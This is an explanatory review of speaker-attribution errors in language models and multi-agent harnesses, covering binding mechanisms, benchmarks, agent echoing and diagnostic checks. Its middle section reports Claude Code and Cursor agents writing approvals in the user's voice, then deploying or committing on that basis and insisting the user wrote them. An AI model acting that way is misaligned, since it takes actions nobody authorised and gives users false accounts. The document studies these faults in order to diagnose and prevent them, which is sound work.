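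In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b-it's answers, and lexical and reflexive retrieval explained many of the rest. The answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms clustered around the group the patch pointed to, so a patch for the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh.

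Of the other two mechanisms, the model relied mainly on the reflexive one for the first item in a group, on the lexical one for the last item, and on both for the middle item.

The 20% figure comes from patched runs in which the researchers forced the signals to disagree, so it is not an accuracy rate. When they made the positional signal agree with whichever of the other two mattered more, Gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave the answer both signals indicated. Without any intervention, accuracy was 98% in one set of tests. A weak positional signal in the middle of a list therefore causes few errors as long as the words identify the right group.

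Longer lists contain more text as well as more facts, so the researchers added filler sentences to the shorter lists to match the length of the 20-group lists. The results stayed close to those without filler, which suggests that the number of facts matters more than the length of the text. But in a more extreme test on Gemma-2-2b-it, about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

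### Combining the three signals

The researchers combined the mechanisms in one formula, which gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The lexical and reflexive signals each add to the score of a single group. The positional signal follows a bell curve, N, so it also adds to the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width, σ, depends on i_P and is greatest in the middle of the list. The weights of the lexical and reflexive signals also vary with the group they point to.

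In the four-fact example, the patch's positional signal points to place 2, its lexical signal (the name) to place 1 and its reflexive signal (the pointer) to place 3. Suppose, with weights made up for illustration, that the positional signal adds 2 points at place 2, 1 point one place away and 0.1 points two places away, while the lexical signal adds 2.5 points at place 1 and the reflexive signal adds 0.5 points at place 3. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

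| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 72% |
| jam | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16% |
| pie | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| tea | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2% |

Without the patch, all three signals point to place 4, so "tea" gets 5 points and, with the same weights, a probability of 97%. The model can be very reliable in ordinary use even though its positional signal is spread over several places.

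To fit the real weights, the researchers used average results for all 8,000 combinations of the three places in a list of 20, with 150 patched runs for each. On combinations held back for testing, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma-2-2b-it in the task about musicians, where 1 means identical. The paper's abstract reports this as "95% agreement", but it measures similarity between whole sets of probabilities, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. A version that used only the exact place in the order scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. A version with all three signals but no spread in the positional signal scored 0.85.

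### A prediction for a 20-turn transcript

If models link speaker labels to claims in a transcript as they link names to foods in a list of facts, they should make the fewest errors about the first and last messages. When they get the speaker of a middle message wrong, they should tend to name the speaker of a neighbouring one. For example, if Ada, Ben and Cal exchange 20 messages and Ben reports in the tenth that test 7 fails, a model that misattributes the report should tend to name the speaker of the ninth or eleventh message. This is a prediction based on lists of facts, not a finding about transcripts.

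There should be fewer such errors when a claim has distinctive wording. If only Ben mentions test 7, the model can use those words to find his message. If the neighboring messages are about tests 6 and 8 failing, the wording is less distinctive and the model has to rely more on message order. The study didn't vary how similar the facts were, but it found that when the text lacked the word a lexical or reflexive signal pointed to, the model fell back on position and its answers were spread around the correct one.

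Transcripts also repeat speakers, whereas each name appeared only once in these lists, and repetition could hide some errors. If three agents speak in strict rotation, for example, a model that is off by three messages still names the right agent. The models in the study also had to answer immediately, and written reasoning might prevent many of these errors.

### Scores with correct speaker labels

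Many benchmarks of multi-speaker attribution use recorded or synthetic speech. A voice assistant can fail on them by mistaking one voice for another, or by identifying the speaker of each sentence correctly but still linking a claim to the wrong person. Agents that exchange text can only make the second kind of error, so the most relevant scores for them come from models that received a correct transcript with correct speaker labels.

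*Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces SpeakerBind, a benchmark in which 2 to 10 users talk separately to the same assistant. The benchmark interleaves their sessions into one history, which averages 138 to 187 turns depending on the task. Several users discuss the same subjects but give different facts, so a model can't identify the right fact from the subject alone. In one task, the model must report everything a user has said on a subject, such as all their hobbies. In another, it must report how something changed over time, such as when the user is available. In the third, it must report what a user later did about an earlier goal.

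*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests comprehension with discussions in which three people disagree about a question and then ask the assistant about the conversation, including who made a certain claim and who disagreed with whom. Labelled transcripts call the speakers "Speaker1", "Speaker2" and so on, so the model also has to work out their names from what they call each other.

*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) contains 1,031 questions about synthetic group chats of 4 to 30 members. The questions fall into nine categories, including speaker attribution. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave two models these questions along with the full conversation.

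| Questions | Speakers | Model | Correct transcript with speakers | Correct transcript without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerBind, all three tasks | 2–10 | Qwen3.5-9B | 71.9% | 24.2% |
| MP-Bench, all comprehension questions | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 4.8% |
| MP-Bench, questions answered by a speaker's name | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.9% | 27.3% |
| SocialMemBench, attribution questions | 4–30 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.8% | not reported |
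| SocialMemBench, attribution questions | 4–30 | GPT-5.6-luna | 82.5% | not reported |

The gaps between the last two columns show that models make good use of labels. In SpeakerBind, Xu and colleagues also replaced the labels with markers made from recordings of the speakers' voices. When they attached the wrong markers to the messages containing the answer, Qwen3.5-9B gave the original answer only 3% of the time, compared with 70% when the markers were right. At least in this benchmark, the model relied on the markers and could not guess the user from the content.

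Some other tests are much less informative about attribution. On a set of questions about real meetings, Xu and colleagues found that the same model scored 84.4% with speaker labels and 81.8% without them, so a high score there is almost no evidence that a model can track who said what.

Giving a model correct speaker labels removes errors caused by mishearing who spoke. On MP-Bench's name questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3% from audio and about 94% with correct labels, so mishearing accounted for about 16 points of its shortfall and everything else for about 6. The benchmark also includes a game in which the assistant must speak after one particular player and otherwise stay silent. The model chose correctly 98.4% of the time with correct labels and 52.7% from audio, where guessing would score 50%. In SpeakerBind, replacing correct labels with ones inferred from the voices lowered the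 score by only 2 points, and most of the errors remained even with correct labels.

Some of the remaining errors are not binding errors. Qwen3.5-9B scored 56.9% on SpeakerBind's task of collecting everything a user said, but a model can fail this task by overlooking one fact, even if it credits every fact correctly. Qwen3.5-9B scored 80.1% on the task about changes over time and 78.7% on the remaining task. Xu and colleagues calculate that a model with no information about who was speaking would score 37% and 50% on these two tasks, respectively. Qwen3.5-9B therefore covered about 68% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the first and 57% on the second.

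MP-Bench probably makes binding look easier than it is. Shih and colleagues kept only questions that a text model could answer with the speakers' names but not without them. This filter makes sense for a test of hearing, but it removes the questions that a model gets wrong despite correct labels.

In the table, attribution accuracy is 94% in short conversations between three people and about 75% in long ones with more speakers, but the models and questions also differ. The highest result comes from a large commercial model on filtered questions, and the lowest from a model with 9 billion parameters on questions designed to include competing facts. The number of speakers and turns could therefore account for most of the difference or almost none of it.

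### When the transcript is too long to read

Systems with very long histories usually store them in a memory and give the model only the parts that seem relevant. In *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the best memory system tested answered 46.0% of questions about group conversations correctly, and a simple keyword search matched or beat most of the memory systems. A wrong answer may mean that the system never retrieved the right message, so these scores can't measure binding. Zheng and colleagues could not run the comparison with the full transcript on this benchmark because its histories exceeded the models' input limits.

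On SocialMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 90.0% of the attribution questions correctly when one version of their memory system selected the evidence, compared with 73.8% when it read the full transcript. That system stores each message word for word with its speaker, alongside notes on each person and on the group. The gap suggests that a model can misattribute a claim when reading a long transcript but get it right when it sees a few relevant messages. With GPT-5.6-luna, however, the scores were 83.8% with the memory system and 82.5% with the full transcript. All the percentages for this category fit a total of 80 questions, so the gap is 13 questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one for GPT-5.6-luna.

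Models did far worse when asked where every member of the group stood. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a fully correct answer 18.2% of the time with the whole transcript, and GPT-5.6-luna 4.5%. Models could score this low even if they attribute most individual views correctly. A model that gets each person right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten members of a group right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). An agent that has to summarise its whole team's views faces the same difficulty.

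Zheng and colleagues also describe a typical error that correct labels don't prevent, in which a system reports one person's judgement of another as that other person's own statement. If a correctly labelled message from Cal says "Ben is worried about Friday", Ada might report that Ben said he was worried.

### Larger groups and joint tasks

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying only the number of speakers. It tested 13 voice assistants in 100 scenarios, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with versions of each scenario for 2 or 3 participants and for 4 to 7. The four commercial systems that could use tools completed 20% to 29% fewer tasks with the larger groups than with the smaller ones.

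Task success can fall as groups grow, though, even if the systems track speakers equally well, because the assistant must satisfy everyone at once. Suppose an assistant handles each person's request correctly 90% of the time, regardless of group size. It will satisfy everyone in a group of three 73% of the time and everyone in a group of five 59% of the time, a relative fall of 19%. The measured falls are slightly larger, but they could have the same cause.

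The benchmark also has an attribution score, which covers whether the assistant answers the right person, recognises people's roles and remembers who asked for what. The five commercial systems scored 61% to 69% in scenarios without tools. The four that could use tools scored 76% to 85% in a different set of scenarios that required them. In one case with five participants, Gemini 3.8 Live mistook the restaurant's server for the person organising the bill and twice looked up the reservation under the organiser's identity. Since all the systems worked from audio, it could have misheard.

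In a further experiment that partly separates the causes, Lin and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model, increasing amounts of help in the scenarios without tools. It completed 19.4% of tasks with no help, 26.8% when people stopped talking over one another, 29.6% when it also received the correct speaker, addressee and owner of each request, and 31.4% when it also received a structured summary of each person's goals and limits. This weak model still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks after being told who wanted what, so planning for several people must be a large part of its difficulty.

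### Varying speakers, turns and distance separately

A direct test would put the same claims into many versions of a transcript and change one thing at a time. The correct labels should be present throughout, and the model should see the whole text.

| What changes | Possible values | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of speakers | 2, 4, 8 | claims, number of turns, total length |
| Number of turns | 8, 24, 72 | claims in question, number of speakers, total length |
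| Distance from the label | claim at the start, middle or end of a long message | number of speakers and turns, message length |

The factor in the last row matters because no study discussed here has varied it in a transcript. *Mixing Mechanisms* put filler between groups of facts, so each name always stayed close to what it was paired with.

Guessing is easier with fewer speakers, so the scores need a correction. For n equally likely speakers, it is

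corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Correcting for chance lowers a raw score of 80% to 60% with two speakers and to 78% with ten. Without the correction, a model could seem to get worse as speakers are added when only its chance of guessing correctly has fallen.

Wrong answers would be as useful as the scores because they could show how the model attributes messages. Errors on neighbouring messages would suggest that it tracks order only roughly, and errors on messages with similar wording would suggest lexical retrieval. If the model confused agents that write alike, wherever their messages were, it would be relying on style. To distinguish these explanations, the test should vary the order in which agents speak and present the same claim with and without a close imitation nearby.

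## Whether observed mix-ups come from the model or the surrounding software

Researchers who run benchmarks on text transcripts know which labels the model received, but people who use commercial agents usually don't. When a coding agent attributes its own words to its user, the model may have misread a correct label, or the harness may have supplied a wrong one. Reports from 2026 describe both faults, including one case in which they occurred together.

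### Instructions nobody typed

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes two conversations with Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude to list the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other, Claude asked whether to rerun an incomplete search for flights, then answered in Dwyer's voice that this was enough and that he would check the missing routes himself.

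In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (April 2026) argued that the fault was in the harness. He thought it was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written them. He later added that several readers doubted this, because people had seen similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The errors also seemed to occur mostly when a conversation neared the model's input limit.

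Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, saw a similar problem that month while Claude Code was monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then followed the instructions in it. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Someone replied to Young with a log from late March in which Claude asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history). A notice then appeared that another agent had finished an experiment. The next line contained approval for the commit and a request for a new default setting, but the user had typed neither.

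In each case, a line appears in the user's voice, and the model then treats it as the user's. The model almost certainly wrote these lines, since a harness is very unlikely to compose a remark about flight prices. It is unclear which tag the line had when the model read it again. Dwyer's original view was that it had a user tag, which the model read correctly. The rival view is that the model ignored an assistant tag because the line sounded like a user.

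The rival view fits the finding that style can outweigh role tags, although the experiments described earlier did not put user-style text under an assistant tag. The wording also counts against Dwyer's explanation, because "Please deploy" reads like a request, not a model's notes to itself. In the log from March, the interface displayed the false approval as Claude's output, with the same bullet as Claude's replies and a different marker from the one used for what the user typed. This favours the rival view in that case, but the display doesn't prove which tag the model received.

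### What the harness puts under the user tag

None of these reports includes the exact token stream, but *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's source code, shows how the software labels messages. It contains instructions for a main agent that assigns work to other agents. According to these instructions, the other agents' results arrive in the user role and look like messages from the user. Ben's and Cal's messages reach Ada's model in the same way.

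In 88 saved Claude Code conversations, sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted 17,305 entries with the user role and found that a person could not plausibly have typed 86.7% of them. Nearly all of those were tool results. The user role in these logs is therefore a poor indicator of whether a person wrote a message. The count covers only saved logs, and Anthropic's servers may tag tool results differently when they build the token stream.

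This design could contribute to false approvals. After Claude asks a question, the next message in the user role is normally the answer. If a notice from another agent arrives in that role instead, the model may continue as though the user had replied. The log from March contains this sequence of a question, a notice and an approval.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an explanation of Dwyer's cases. The closest thing is a line in its July 2026 release notes. Notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The word "fabricated" suggests that the model wrote the approvals, but the fix suggests that unclear notices from the harness contributed. Anthropic's longer April account of quality problems describes a fault that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but doesn't list speaker mix-ups.

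Some faults were clearly in the harness. Anthropic fixed one in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input, so such a message could approve an action that was waiting for permission. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of release notes from May to July, lists related changes. A message from another session no longer carries the user's permissions, and an agent that assigns work to another agent can't give approval on the user's behalf. Rules like these can limit the damage even when the model gets the source wrong, because the harness can check where a message came from without relying on its wording.

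An ambiguous message doesn't always mislead the model. In a published *Claude Code transcript*, an automated script sent Claude an instruction to push its changes to a remote repository. Claude noted in its reasoning that the user had not approved this, and waited.

Anyone who tries to reproduce Dwyer's cases now may be testing different inputs. Syraxius reports in *Normalize Claude Code system messages* that newer versions of Claude Code send system messages mid-conversation, which caused errors in other software that expected only user and assistant messages. In November, Anthropic (2026) moved text attached by certain add-ons from a system message to the user's turn.

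### Two faults in one conversation

The clearest diagnosis comes from Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. In May 2026, a user running Claude Opus 4.7 reported in a forum thread titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that they were seeing messages they had never sent. After the agent offered several options, a message choosing option B appeared, with a date and the tags Cursor puts around a user's request, and the agent acted on it.

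Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. Cursor's software was adding a message with an instruction to continue an interrupted reply, even when the reply was complete. The model was also copying the tags for user messages into its output. The software did not neutralise these tags, so the copied text could look like a real message. Together these faults created a loop that used up the user's quota.

Cursor staff later said that newer versions of the software inserted far fewer unwanted messages, but that they were still tracking the false user messages. The people who made the diagnosis had access to Cursor's internal records, which users who post screenshots don't have.

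### How to tell the faults apart

With the right records, the check is fairly simple:

1. Save the exact token stream for the call in which the model acted on the disputed line, along with the raw output of earlier calls.
2. Find where the line first appears. If it is in the model's raw output, the model wrote it. If it first appears in an input, a person, another agent or the software supplied it.
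3. Compare the line's role tag and speaker label in the later stream with its true source.
4. Give the model the same stream and ask who wrote the line. Use neutral wording and repeat the question several times.

The harness caused a misattribution if the model's answer follows a wrong tag or label, and the model caused it if the tag and label are correct. Correcting only the tag or label and rerunning the model is a further test, because an error that disappears must have depended on that tag or label.

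The question has to be neutral because suggestions can influence a model's answer. In the log from March, the user wrote that they had not typed the approval, and Claude immediately agreed. In Dwyer's case, Claude insisted that he had written the line. Neither answer shows which tag the model received. With an open model, researchers could also use role probes to check which role the model assigns to the text.

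The necessary records are only partly available for commercial agents. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, Claude Code's saved transcripts contain the user's prompts, the assistant's text and the tool results in full. Anthropic has also added an option to log the model's response text. These records help show who wrote a line, but the harness produces them, so a labelling fault could also affect the log. They also contain lists of messages rather than the token stream, which researchers can save when they use an open model.

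Suppose Cal asks for a delay until Monday in the release discussion, and someone later asks Ada who wanted the delay. The table shows what Ada's model would receive and how it would answer under each fault.

| What went wrong | Cal's request in Ada's input | Ada's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | user tag, "Cal: Please delay the release to Monday." | "Cal did." |
| The harness dropped the label | user tag, "Please delay the release to Monday." | "The person who set the task did." |
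| The harness used the wrong label | user tag, "Ben: Please delay the release to Monday." | "Ben did." |
| The harness used the wrong tag and no label | assistant tag, "Please delay the release to Monday." | "I did." |
| The model misread a correct label | user tag, "Cal: Please delay the release to Monday." | "Ben did." |

In all three harness faults, Ada's answer is false but matches the input. A dropped label may be the most dangerous, because in this format only the person's messages have no label. Without its label, Cal's request would appear to have the person's authority.

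In a case like Dwyer's, Ada would ask the person whether to confirm Friday, then write "Yes, go ahead" in the same message. If the harness saves the whole message under the assistant tag and Ada later cites the person's approval, the model has misread a correct tag. If the harness saves "Yes, go ahead" separately under the user tag, the model has read the tag correctly, but the tag is wrong. The model would still be partly responsible, because it wrote an approval that nobody gave.

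### When the scoring makes the error

Agents can attribute a claim correctly and still receive a bad score for it. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), three agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. In one condition, the agents exchanged no messages. In another, each received the others' full outputs, and pairs of agents also compared summaries and looked for contradictions.

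A language model judge checked each output against six facts and flagged each fact that the output contradicted. With agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full sharing. Rodrigues first took this as a sign that errors were spreading between agents. But the judge also flagged agents for reporting another agent's error. If the planner wrote that the booking agent had listed Lisbon although the task was about Barcelona, the judge counted Lisbon as the planner's error.

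For the re-score, three other models labelled the saved outputs again and separated wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else:

mention score = asserted score + attributed score

Rodrigues later ran new trials with Claude Opus 5.5 as both the agents and the judge. The scores below are shares of all the facts checked.

| Agents | Messages | Asserted | Attributed | Mention score |
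|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | none | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Haiku 4.5 | all shared | 0.104 | 0.369 | 0.473 |
| Opus 5.5 | none | 0.156 | 0.189 | 0.345 |
| Opus 5.5 | all shared | 0.018 | 0.555 | 0.573 |

With Opus agents, sharing reduced wrong assertions by almost nine-tenths but raised the mention score, which counts every mention of a wrong value, by about two-thirds. The agents now saw the booking agent's wrong destination and discussed it, but they attributed about 97% of the wrong values they mentioned to another source. This is good evidence that they kept other sources' claims separate from their own. The mention score would make the team look worse for sharing, and would favour agents that kept quiet about a disagreement.

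The original judge may have understood who was speaking. Its instructions told it to flag every contradictory statement, and the newer judges' labels showed a similar increase when Rodrigues counted mentions. The mistake was treating the result as a measure of what agents themselves believed or claimed. This error favours conditions in which agents share less, because agents can't report a teammate's mistake if they never see it.

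The fall in wrong assertions also needs an explanation other than good attribution. It probably came mostly from the booking agent, which could notice the conflict and stop presenting the wrong destination as fact. With Haiku agents, the booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 96% of its outputs without messages and 80% with full sharing, and reported the conflict in the rest. Both the shared messages and the comparison of summaries may have helped.

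An output can be labelled "attributed" even if it names the wrong source. Of 50 outputs by the Haiku planner and advisor under full sharing, Rodrigues classed 44 as crediting the wrong destination to the booking agent. Three credited it to the wrong agent, and three were borderline. Those three wrong credits are among the few first-hand examples of agents in a team crediting a teammate's statement to someone else. An AI tool prepared the classification and Rodrigues confirmed it, so it isn't an independent human count.

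The Opus result comes from 16 trials per condition and has no human labels. With a different judge, Claude Fable 5.1, the fall in wrong assertions was similar, from 0.212 to 0.047. The prompts asked agents to point out conflicts, but sharing still increased attributed mentions in new Haiku trials without those requests.

Results for weaker agents were less clear. In the new Haiku trials with the original prompts, sharing lowered the asserted score by 0.051 if two judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. With Llama-3.3-70B agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination as fact. Some agents may therefore have adopted the error, though far less often than the original score indicated.

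### Altered accounts of earlier dialogue

An agent can also name the right speaker but misreport what they said. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) collects such errors from long working sessions between one person and one model. In one case, the user said they would return to a software framework and unify it later, but needed to get away from it that day. The model agreed and offered a plan with no "later we'll unify". Bensen reads this as turning a postponed commitment into a rejected one.

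In 40 scripted sessions with models from ten families, no model identified this reversal without help. This could mean that the error is hard to notice, or that Bensen's reading is debatable, since the model may only have meant that the day's plan should leave unification out. Bensen assessed the answers alone and changed the questions during the study.

In another example, the user asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a methods section, and the model replied that "you've been sneaking" it in, although the user and the model had written the document together. Bensen interprets this as the model losing track of its own contribution. One pronoun is weak evidence for that, but a similar change in a team's transcript could shift responsibility from Ada to Ben.

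In both examples, the original words were still in the conversation, so these errors appear to come from the model. The harness can make such an error permanent if it replaces old messages with a summary. Anthropic says Claude Code can summarise a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens after it has been idle and use the summary from then on. If Ada's model wrote in such a summary that Cal had rejected Friday altogether, later calls would receive this as the record, and a model that repeated it would be reading its input correctly. The check would then have to use the messages from before the summary.

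## Why agents start to speak like their partners

When two agents negotiate, one sometimes takes on its partner's role mid-conversation, so that a customer begins to talk like the seller. This is called echoing, and it is an attribution failure if it happens because the agent has lost track of which messages are its own. Two studies of paired agents suggest that misleading role tags can cause a lot of echoing, but agents also echo when the tags are right. Training models to act as helpers probably contributes, and so might a tendency to repeat phrases already in the transcript.

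### Customers that talk like sellers

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent and a seller agent negotiate a hotel booking, a car sale or a purchase of industrial supplies. Each agent had its own identity, instructions, tools and scoring rule, and the two shared only their messages. In the hotel task, the customer scored a point for every dollar it saved on a budget of $150 a night, while the hotel agent had to maximize revenue. The researchers paired each of 22 customers with each of three sellers, counting one model at different reasoning settings as different customers, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations.

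In one conversation, a hotel agent running on GPT-5 offers a room for $140. The customer agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepts and gives the name John Smith, and the hotel agent confirms the booking. The customer agent then confirms the same booking back to the hotel agent, calls it Mr. Smith, welcomes it to the hotel and asks whether it needs help with anything else.

Success rates don't reveal this failure, because 93.2% of all conversations ended in a deal. Echoing doesn't always cost the customer money either. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer agreed. The customer still got $1,000 off, so an agent can take on its partner's language while pursuing its own aims.

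GPT-4o judged each completed conversation, reporting whether an agent had left its role, which agent had done so and which message first showed it. The judge agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time, and the reviewers confirmed 87% of the cases it flagged. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a review of 150 conversations, although the published percentages match 82 agreements out of 90. The choice of judge matters more, because on one sample GPT-4o flagged 28% of the conversations while three other models flagged 38% to 46%. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating exactly how common echoing is.

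Across models, the rates ran from 5% to 70%. The table shows some of them.

| Customer's model | Echoing in sales conversations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the type of sale |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the type of sale |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the type of sale |

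Reasoning before each message helped only a little. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations when its instructions said it represented only the customer's interests.

Echoing was less common when a patient agent consulted a doctor agent, but a model's rate in one setting did not reliably predict its rate in another. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of these conversations and the Gemini 2.5 models in 15% to 18%, while Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30%, well above its average in sales conversations.

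### Late in the conversation

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and it became more likely as conversations went on. This may be because an agent's instructions lose influence as more text follows them, an explanation that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) draws from several earlier studies. But the sales conversations lasted only about nine turns, so turn 7.6 is often near when the two sides close the deal. In the hotel example, the customer began speaking like the seller right after the booking, when a seller would normally sum up and say goodbye. The type of message due next may matter as much as the length of the conversation. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the agents settle several bookings in a row.

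Shekkizhar and colleagues also had each agent fill in a short description of its role before writing its message. The harness passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to 9%, which suggests that the agents still had information about their roles but did not always use it.

However, the 9% is not directly comparable with the overall rates, because the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models could not combine tools with this format, so the test left out the model that echoed most. It also included GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which seldom echoed to begin with.

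### Rewriting the history for each agent

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed how the harness presents the conversation. Their agents were a client with a personal problem and a responder who talked it over with them. The harness stores each message with the name of its speaker and without any role tag:

history = ((s₁, c₁), (s₂, c₂), …, (sₜ, cₜ))

Here s is the speaker of a message and c is its content. Before agent i writes, the harness replaces the names with labels that describe the speakers from i's point of view:

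view of agent i = ((φᵢ(s₁), c₁), (φᵢ(s₂), c₂), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ))

φᵢ(s) = SELF if s is agent i, and PARTNER if s is the other agent

The words and their order stay the same. Luo and Laban tested this only with two agents, but they also describe a version for more than two, in which each partner keeps its own label. The table shows this version for Ada, Ben and Cal.

| Stored message | Label for Ada | Label for Ben | Label for Cal |
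|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: "I propose that we release on Friday." | SELF | PARTNER(Ada) | PARTNER(Ada) |
| Ben: "Test 7 fails." | PARTNER(Ben) | SELF | PARTNER(Ben) |
| Cal: "Please delay the release to Monday." | PARTNER(Cal) | PARTNER(Cal) | SELF |

A simpler option in the same paper labels all the other agents OTHER, which would no longer distinguish Ben from Cal. The version that labels each partner separately is better for a team.

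The formula doesn't specify how the harness writes these labels into the token stream. SELF could become the assistant tag or a word at the start of a line. The format in the running example already separates an agent's own messages from each partner's, so a team that uses it shouldn't expect a large improvement from the formula.

### Did echoing fall to zero?

Luo and Laban compared the rewritten history with an ordinary transcript whose role labels were not adapted to each agent. They ran every combination of three models as client and responder. The table shows the share of conversations with echoing when one model played both parts, according to an automatic judge (Qwen-max) and two trained human annotators.

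| Model | Ordinary history, judge | Ordinary history, people | Rewritten history, judge | Rewritten history, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.0% | 82.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.0% | 41.0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 16.0% | 19.0% | 7.2% | 0% |

In the six pairings of different models, the human ratings also fell to zero, from between 9% and 63%.

The paper gives two accounts of which conversations the annotators read. According to the main text, they read all the conversations with rewritten histories and a random 50 per pairing with ordinary ones. According to the caption of the results table, they read only conversations that the judge had flagged. The caption can't be right for the ordinary histories, because the annotators found more echoing than the judge did in eight of the nine pairings. For the rewritten histories, a rate of zero fits both accounts. If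 the caption is right for those, the annotators didn't look for echoing that the judge had missed, and with ordinary histories the judge missed about 14% of the cases they found.

Annotators confirmed 97% of the cases the judge flagged when histories were ordinary, but none when histories were rewritten. That is also odd, because the judge flagged more than a fifth of the DeepSeek conversations with rewritten histories. Perhaps rewriting removed the obvious cases and left only borderline ones, but I wouldn't take the zero literally.

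The improvement for GPT-4o-mini is convincing under any of the ratings. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge's rate fell by less than a third, and with DeepSeek as the client and GPT-4o-mini as the responder, it rose from 4% to 7%.

Rewriting the history did less to keep clients in character. Luo and Laban asked each client about its values, ways of coping with stress and motivation, once before the conversation and again during it. They turned the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, written E below, and measured how far the answers had moved:

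drift = 1 − cos(E(answer before), E(answer during))

Average drift fell by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question, and DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable change. An agent can evidently stop speaking for its partner and still drift from its assigned character.

### Ambiguous labels

Luo and Laban offer three explanations of echoing, which they regard as complementary: ambiguous labels, training as a helper, and feedback from the text of the conversation. The clearest example of ambiguous labels is a harness that gives both agents the same transcript, with the client's messages under the user tag and the responder's under the assistant tag. On the client's turn, its model also writes under the assistant tag. All the earlier messages under that tag came from the responder, so a model that simply follows the format will continue as the responder.

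Luo and Laban's explanation implies that their ordinary histories had this kind of mismatch. Their results therefore show that fixing misleading labels can prevent a good deal of echoing, but not that agents with correct labels lose track of who is speaking.

The sales agents provide a better test because their histories already separated each agent's messages from its partner's. Shekkizhar and colleagues published code for an unsuccessful fix meant to remind an agent of its identity, and that code finds the agent's latest message by looking for the assistant role. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds of conversations, so misplaced assistant tags can't be the whole explanation.

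It may also have been unclear to the customer agents who the user was. The customer's instructions said it was booking a room on behalf of a human, but the seller's messages presumably arrived under the user tag, where a model normally receives messages from the person it works for. In one conversation, a customer running on Gemini 2.5 Flash told the hotel agent that it had saved the offer, described the room "you" would get and asked whether to finalise the booking. The judge's instructions treat such language as the hotel's, but the customer agents had tools for storing offers, and an agent might also say these things when reporting back to its client.

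The reasoning of a Gemini 2.5 Pro customer agent suggests the same, since it planned to give the details it collected "back to the user". Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret this as an instinct to provide service. It could also be a misattribution, with the model mistaking the seller for the human client. Even the strictest version of the instructions, which said the customer was booking for itself, kept the line about acting on behalf of a human.

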